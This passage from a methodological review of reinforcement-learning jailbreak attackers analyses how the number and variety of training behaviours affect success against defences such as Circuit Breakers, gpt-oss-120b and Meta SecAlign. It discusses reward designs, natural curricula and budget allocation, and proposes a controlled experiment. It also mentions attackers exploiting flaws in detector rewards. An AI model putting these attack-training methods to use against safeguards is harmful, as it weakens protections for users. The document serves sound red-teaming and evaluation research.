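| **New to the defence** | 22 of 40 (55%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

In the bottom row, the gap between seen and held-out behaviours is 30 points, give or take about 20. A researcher who had trained both parties on the same behaviours would have compared 31% with 25% and found a gap of 6 points. One who had tested the attacker's reuse on the defence's training behaviours would have compared 55% with 13% and found a gap of more than 40 points. The attacker and the defence are the same in all three comparisons.

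If the attacker broke 6 of the 40 behaviours in the two new categories, the researcher would report that 15% next to the 25% for familiar categories. With 40 behaviours in each set, a 10-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the researcher would have reason to repeat the experiment with other categories left out.

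## How does the number of training behaviours change the attacker?

Published results differ on whether training an attacker on more behaviours makes it better. Shah and colleagues got a better jailbreak attacker from 15 behaviours than from 100. Burzyński and colleagues' method almost always failed with one behaviour but worked well with eight. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the number of behaviours.

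### When more behaviours made the attacker worse

Shah and colleagues' only evidence is one sentence in their training details, where they write that training on all 100 behaviours "led to lower efficiency and poorer results". They give no figures and don't say whether the two attackers made the same number of attempts. The final attacker's training visited each behaviour three times, with 40 attempts per visit, for a total of 1,800 attempts. Doing the same for 100 behaviours would have taken 12,000 attempts, and "lower efficiency" may simply refer to that increase. With a limit of 1,800 attempts, training would have included only 45 visits, so the attacker would not have practised 55 of the 100 behaviours.

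The poorer results were probably on seen behaviours. If the attacker was trained on all 100 behaviours used in the final evaluation, none were left to hold out, and the remark is not evidence of how well the attacker would have handled new requests.

A hundred training examples isn't too many in general. Shah and colleagues trained their "Hacked!" attackers on 100 tasks, but these attackers had more than ten times as many attempts and always had to elicit the same word.

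In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) compared attackers trained on 5, 20, 50 and all 520 of the harmful questions in AdvBench. They attacked four open models with one to four billion parameters and repeated the training with five random seeds. Against all four models, the attacker did best with 20 questions and worst with five. They plot these results but give no exact figures.

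Their attacker is much simpler than the others in this comparison. It is a small neural network that picks one of five edits at each step, such as shortening or rephrasing. A separate language model then applies the edit to a template with a slot for the harmful question. An attempt succeeds if the target's response contains no refusal words and closely resembles a reference answer from a model without safety training. With the default 20 questions, the attacker raised the success rate against Alibaba's Qwen3-4B from 16% for unmodified questions to 46% or 63%, depending on the reward. The best number of questions for choosing among five edits may differ a lot from the best number for an attacker that can write anything.

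The paper describes no separate test questions, so the scores appear to come from the training questions. This makes one of its explanations doubtful. Mohammedalamen and colleagues suggest that an attacker trained on five questions memorises their details instead of learning patterns that work across questions, but memorising should raise the score on those same questions. A likelier cause of the low score is that five questions give the network too little feedback, since the program attacks several questions in parallel and learns from each. Each training set was also scored on different questions, so the five might just have been hard.

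They suggest that the drop at 520 questions occurs because so many questions confuse the attacker. There are at least two other possible explanations. If the total number of attempts stayed the same, the attacker had only one twenty-sixth as many attempts at each question as it would have had with 20 questions. They may also have tuned the learning rate and other settings for 20 questions, the number in their standard set-up.

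The definition of the reward could matter too. In the main text, it is the average similarity to the reference answers, but the formula in the appendix uses the highest similarity on any one question. Under that formula, a template that works on a single question gets the same reward as one that works on all of them. The more questions the program tries in parallel, the easier it is to get that reward without learning anything general.

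### When more behaviours made it better

Burzyński and colleagues' result concerns the reward based on a copy of the target with weakened refusals, known as the propensity bound. For each attack prompt *x*, the copy writes a response *y*, and the attacker's reward is

λ × J(x, y) + log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)

J is the judge's score, and λ sets its weight. The probabilities of that response from the original target and from the copy are p and q. The reward rises as the original target becomes more likely to give the harmful response, even if it hasn't given one yet. In principle this solves the problem of a target that refuses everything. (The version in the main experiments also samples a response from the original target and uses whichever reward is higher.)

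The table compares this reward with the other two training methods. The single-behaviour columns average over the four behaviours that the researchers selected for each target because they were hard. All figures are success rates per attempt. Gemma 4 ran with reasoning switched off.

| Training method | Gemma 4, one behaviour, seen | Gemma 4, eight behaviours, held-out | gpt-oss-120b, one behaviour, seen | gpt-oss-120b, eight behaviours, held-out |
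|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reinforcement learning | 0% | 7.0% | 4% | 56.4% |
| Staged targets | 16% | 44.2% | 45% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 2% | 60.0% | under 0.1% | 62.8% |

With the propensity bound, attackers trained on eight behaviours did far better on requests they had never practised than single-behaviour attackers did on the one request they had practised thousands of times. Some of the held-out behaviours are easier, which explains part of the difference but can't explain all of it. On the four requests that the researchers hadn't selected as hard for gpt-oss-120b, single-behaviour attackers trained with the propensity bound never exceeded 0.1%, although direct reinforcement learning did well on three of them.

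The joint attacker did much better than the single-behaviour attackers even though it wrote fewer training prompts for each behaviour. A single-behaviour attacker wrote 25,600 prompts for its one behaviour. The joint attacker wrote 102,400 prompts against Gemma 4, or 12,800 per behaviour, which is half as many. Against gpt-oss-120b it wrote 51,200, or 6,400 per behaviour, which is a quarter as many.

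Burzyński and colleagues tested two explanations for the single-behaviour failures, using a request about one explosive. The first was that the attacker often refused to write attack prompts. When they started from a version they had already trained not to refuse, only one of three runs had any success, at 7.8% per attempt. The second was that 64 prompts per update were too few, since joint training used 256. Three runs with 256 prompts per update had no successes. The most plausible remaining reason why joint training worked is the presence of other behaviours in the training set, although six runs on one request are weak evidence.

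Variety may have a similar benefit in prompt injection. In *PISmith*, an attacker trained on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset succeeded on 87% of single attempts against a version of Meta SecAlign, averaged over 13 benchmarks. An attacker trained on 300 examples, 100 from each of three datasets, reached 99%. Both scored 100% with ten attempts, so the improvement would not have been visible in a best-of-10 score. The number of examples and the number of datasets both tripled, so the improvement could come from either or both.

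Padmakumar and colleagues also ran early experiments with a single goal. The single-goal attacker usually produced simpler attacks than their general attacker and more often exploited flaws in the reward. But its reward came from one of garak's detectors instead of a judge model, and such detectors are often easier to exploit, so the change in reward alone could explain the difference.

### Easier behaviours as a natural curriculum

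Burzyński and colleagues connect their results to a hypothesis from Chowdhury, Schwettmann and Steinhardt, who in 2025 trained a single attacker on 48 behaviours. Related behaviours of varying difficulty may provide a *natural curriculum*, in which the attacker learns from the easier behaviours what it needs for the harder ones. Nobody has to put the behaviours in order, because at the start only the easy ones produce any successes for the attacker to learn from.

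For example, suppose an attempt at a hard behaviour succeeds 0.1% of the time. A group of 64 attempts then has a 6% chance of containing a success, and nearly every update on that behaviour is wasted. If practice on easier behaviours raises the success rate on the hard one to 2%, the chance of a success in the group rises to 73%, and the attacker can learn from the hard behaviour directly.

The results for direct reinforcement learning fit this hypothesis. An attacker with no reinforcement learning could already elicit many of the behaviours from gpt-oss-120b, so joint training on this target had easy behaviours to start from, and all three runs went well. Against Gemma 4, two of the three runs had almost no success. The hypothesis predicts this if few of the eight training behaviours were easy to elicit from Gemma. However, Gemma could also be harder to attack in ways that practice on easy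 behaviours would not help with. A better test would be to take a behaviour on which training had failed, add some easy behaviours to the training set, and score the attacker only on the original one.

Behaviours in ordinary lists vary enough in difficulty for such a curriculum. In *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, Limbach and colleagues used the untrained attacker to generate 2,048 attack prompts for each of ten behaviours. Against Circuit Breakers, all ten behaviours yielded enough responses with a judge score of at least 0.3 to use as good training examples. At a minimum of 0.5, only five did, and at 0.6 only one. An attacker trained on all ten could begin with the behaviours that were easiest to break. Limbach and colleagues designed IHO to work in repeated cycles partly because they expected the improved attacker to break behaviours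 that its earlier versions couldn't.

### Spreading a fixed budget

A larger training set leaves fewer attempts for each behaviour unless the total number of attempts grows with it. Suppose an attacker can make 1,800 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, and divides them equally among the behaviours. With 15 behaviours, each gets 120 attempts, and the chance of at least one success on a given behaviour is 1 − 0.99^120, or 70%. With 100 behaviours, each gets 18 attempts, and the chance falls to 17%.

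| Training behaviours | Attempts at each | At least one success | At least two successes | Expected successes, all behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 120 | 70% | 34% | 18 |
| 45 | 40 | 33% | 6% | 18 |
| 100 | 18 | 17% | 1% | 18 |

The expected total is 18 successes however the attacker divides its attempts. If what the attacker learns from each success works on every behaviour, spreading the attempts over more behaviours does no harm and could help, because the successes would come from about 16 different behaviours instead of about 10. But if each success is useful only for the behaviour it came from, the attacker with 100 behaviours will have learned nothing about more than 80 of them.

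The example leaves out two features of Shah and colleagues' training. Their judge gives partial marks, which makes a small number of attempts less of a handicap than the table suggests. But success rates rise during training, and the attacker can use what it has learned about a behaviour only if it returns to that behaviour. It returned to each of the 15 behaviours twice, whereas with 100 behaviours and the same budget it would not have returned to any.

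Limbach and colleagues measured how many attempts per behaviour their method needs. They trained on one behaviour at a time, for one cycle, and scored the results with EVUS, their measure that averages over thresholds and budgets. With fewer than 128 attempts, results were unstable and EVUS averaged 0.42 to 0.46. It rose to 0.53 with 128 attempts and stayed near that level up to 2,048. When they trained on 60 behaviours jointly, they had about 256 attempts per behaviour in each cycle, twice the 128-attempt minimum. The same budget would give 128 attempts each to 120 behaviours, but only about 30 each to all 520 in AdvBench. The minimum may be lower in joint training, where an attacker can also learn from the other behaviours.

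More options can use up an attacker's budget of attempts in the same way. Mohammedalamen and colleagues doubled the number of edits their attacker could choose from, and its performance fell on all four targets. The larger set included all the original edits, so the attacker could have ignored the new ones, but it apparently had too few attempts to learn which edits were worth using.

### Updates that conflict

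An update that makes the attacker better at eliciting one behaviour can make it worse at eliciting another. The two behaviours may need different approaches, and making one approach more probable makes others less probable. None of these studies measured this effect, so its importance is uncertain.

The order of training could make it worse, because each of Shah and colleagues' updates uses a single behaviour. With 15 behaviours, the attacker gets 14 updates on other behaviours before it returns to the same one, and with 100 it gets 99. If, for illustration, each of those updates erased 2% of what the attacker still retained specifically about the first behaviour, it would keep 75% after 14 updates and 14% after 99.

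When Burzyński and colleagues train jointly with the propensity bound, every update combines four behaviours, so a change that helps with one and hurts the other three partly cancels out before it affects the weights. They also compare each prompt only with others for the same behaviour, which stops the attacker from learning mainly from the easy behaviours.

Updates for different behaviours are less likely to conflict when the behaviours are similar. Burzyński and colleagues trained separate attackers on different chemicals, and these attackers often arrived at the same kinds of framing, so an update for one request would probably have helped with the others. Shah and colleagues' list covers a much wider range of harms. This may partly explain why joint training on eight behaviours worked so well in the first study, while training on 100 gave disappointing results in the second.

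Conflict can also arise when no weights are trained. GCG, the gradient-based search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, can look for a suffix for one request or for a single suffix that works on many. A shared suffix has to suit every request. A trained attacker has more freedom because it can read each request and write a different prompt for it.

Researchers could measure conflict between behaviours directly by testing the attacker on one behaviour just before and just after a training update on another. Repeating this for many pairs would show where training on one behaviour improves the attacker's performance on the other.

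### Memorising requests or learning strategies

The number of behaviours also affects what kind of attack the training rewards. For example, a general approach might work on 5% of attempts at any behaviour, while a tailored wording might work on 20% of attempts at one behaviour and never on the others. Over 1,800 attempts split evenly between the behaviours, the general approach would succeed 90 times, however many behaviours there were. The tailored wording would succeed 360 times if its behaviour were the only one, 24 times if it were one of 15, and fewer than four times if it were one of 100.

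With one behaviour, training therefore strongly favours the tailored wording. With 100, the attacker would have to discover a separate wording for each behaviour from very few successes, while every behaviour would reinforce the general approach. The same reasoning applies to flaws in the reward. A trick that fools one of garak's detectors raises the reward a lot when that detector provides all of it, and much less when it is one of many.

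Limbach and colleagues rely on something like this effect when they increase the number of training behaviours from one to 60. They loosen the penalty that keeps the attacker close to its starting point because, they argue, more varied data already restrains it. No setting was consistently best in their comparison, so the results neither confirm nor refute that reasoning.

A large training set doesn't guarantee that the attacker will learn general strategies. Limbach and colleagues also applied their training method to the attacker from PAIR, which is an ordinary language model rather than a diffusion model. Against Circuit Breakers, its average judge score rose from 0.07 to 0.31 on the training behaviours, but only from 0.01 to 0.05 on the test behaviours. Against the same defence, the diffusion attacker had almost identical EVUS on seen and held-out behaviours. The two attackers also differed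 in settings and length of training. Any of these differences could have mattered more than the number of behaviours.

### Why the two scores can move apart

With a fixed budget, reducing the number of training behaviours gives the attacker more practice on each one but less variety to learn from. The extra practice mainly raises S, the seen score. The loss of variety can lower H, the held-out score, and it also lowers the part of S that comes from general skill. These invented figures show how this could work for behaviours of equal difficulty:

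| Training behaviours | Attempts at each | H | Extra success from practice | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 360 | 15% | 42 points | 57% |
| 15 | 120 | 28% | 25 points | 53% |
| 45 | 40 | 35% | 8 points | 43% |
| 100 | 18 | 30% | 3 points | 33% |

The seen score is highest with five training behaviours, and the held-out score is highest with 45. A researcher who chose the training set by seen score would pick five and get the worst attacker for new requests. Choosing by held-out score would lead the researcher to underestimate by 14 points what a fixed-goal adversary could do.

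The gap between S and H shrinks from 42 points to 3 in this example, although the target and the total number of training attempts stay the same. Two papers could therefore report very different gaps for the same defence simply because their attackers were trained on different numbers of behaviours. Shah and colleagues' 61-point gap for BCT on Phi-4-reasoning comes from an attacker with 15 training behaviours. An attacker trained on 45 behaviours with the same total number of attempts might well have had a smaller gap.

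The order in the table could be different for other sets of behaviours. If the natural-curriculum hypothesis is right, an attacker trained on five hard behaviours could have no successes to learn from, and both scores would be close to zero. Adding ten easier behaviours would then raise both S and H, even though each behaviour got a third of the practice. This is roughly what happened with the propensity bound.

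### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure the effect of the number of behaviours, a researcher would have to vary that number independently of the budget. The researcher could start with 45 varied training behaviours and keep 40 others for the held-out score. The smaller training sets should be nested, so that the set of five is part of the set of 15, which is part of the 45. Every attacker will then have practised on the same five behaviours, so the seen scores can be compared on those five alone. Otherwise, a change in S could just mean that the larger set contained easier behaviours.

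Shah and colleagues' visits of 40 attempts would fit the design well. The cells give the number of attempts per training behaviour:

| Training behaviours | 600 attempts in total | 1,800 attempts in total | 5,400 attempts in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 120 | 360 | 1,080 |
| 15 | 40 | 120 | 360 |
| 45 | – | 40 | 120 |

The researcher would leave out the bottom-left cell because 600 attempts allow only 15 visits to each behaviour. The total budget stays fixed down each column, so each behaviour gets less practice as behaviours are added. Along the diagonal of 120s, each behaviour gets the same amount of practice while the number of other behaviours grows.

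If success on the core five decreases down the columns but stays level along the diagonal, the cause is dilution, and a larger budget will fix it. If success also decreases along the diagonal, the other behaviours are interfering with the core five. If it increases along the diagonal, the attacker is learning something from the other behaviours that it can use on the core five.

Testing the effects of variety and difficulty would require two more attackers, each trained on 15 behaviours with 1,800 attempts. One would train on behaviours from a single category, and the other only on behaviours that an untrained attacker never managed to elicit. Comparing their held-out scores with that of the ordinary 15-behaviour attacker would show how much each factor matters. If the ordinary set includes a few of the same hard behaviours, comparing the ordinary attacker with the hard-only attacker on those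 would also test the natural-curriculum hypothesis.

That makes ten attackers, or 30 training runs with three repeats each. Each repeat should use a different core five, since a score based on only five behaviours would be very imprecise. Training would take 79,200 attempts, and testing every attacker 40 times on each core and held-out behaviour would take another 54,000. The total of 133,200 is slightly less than the 143,360 attempts that Limbach and colleagues' set-up needs to train and test one attacker on JailbreakBench.
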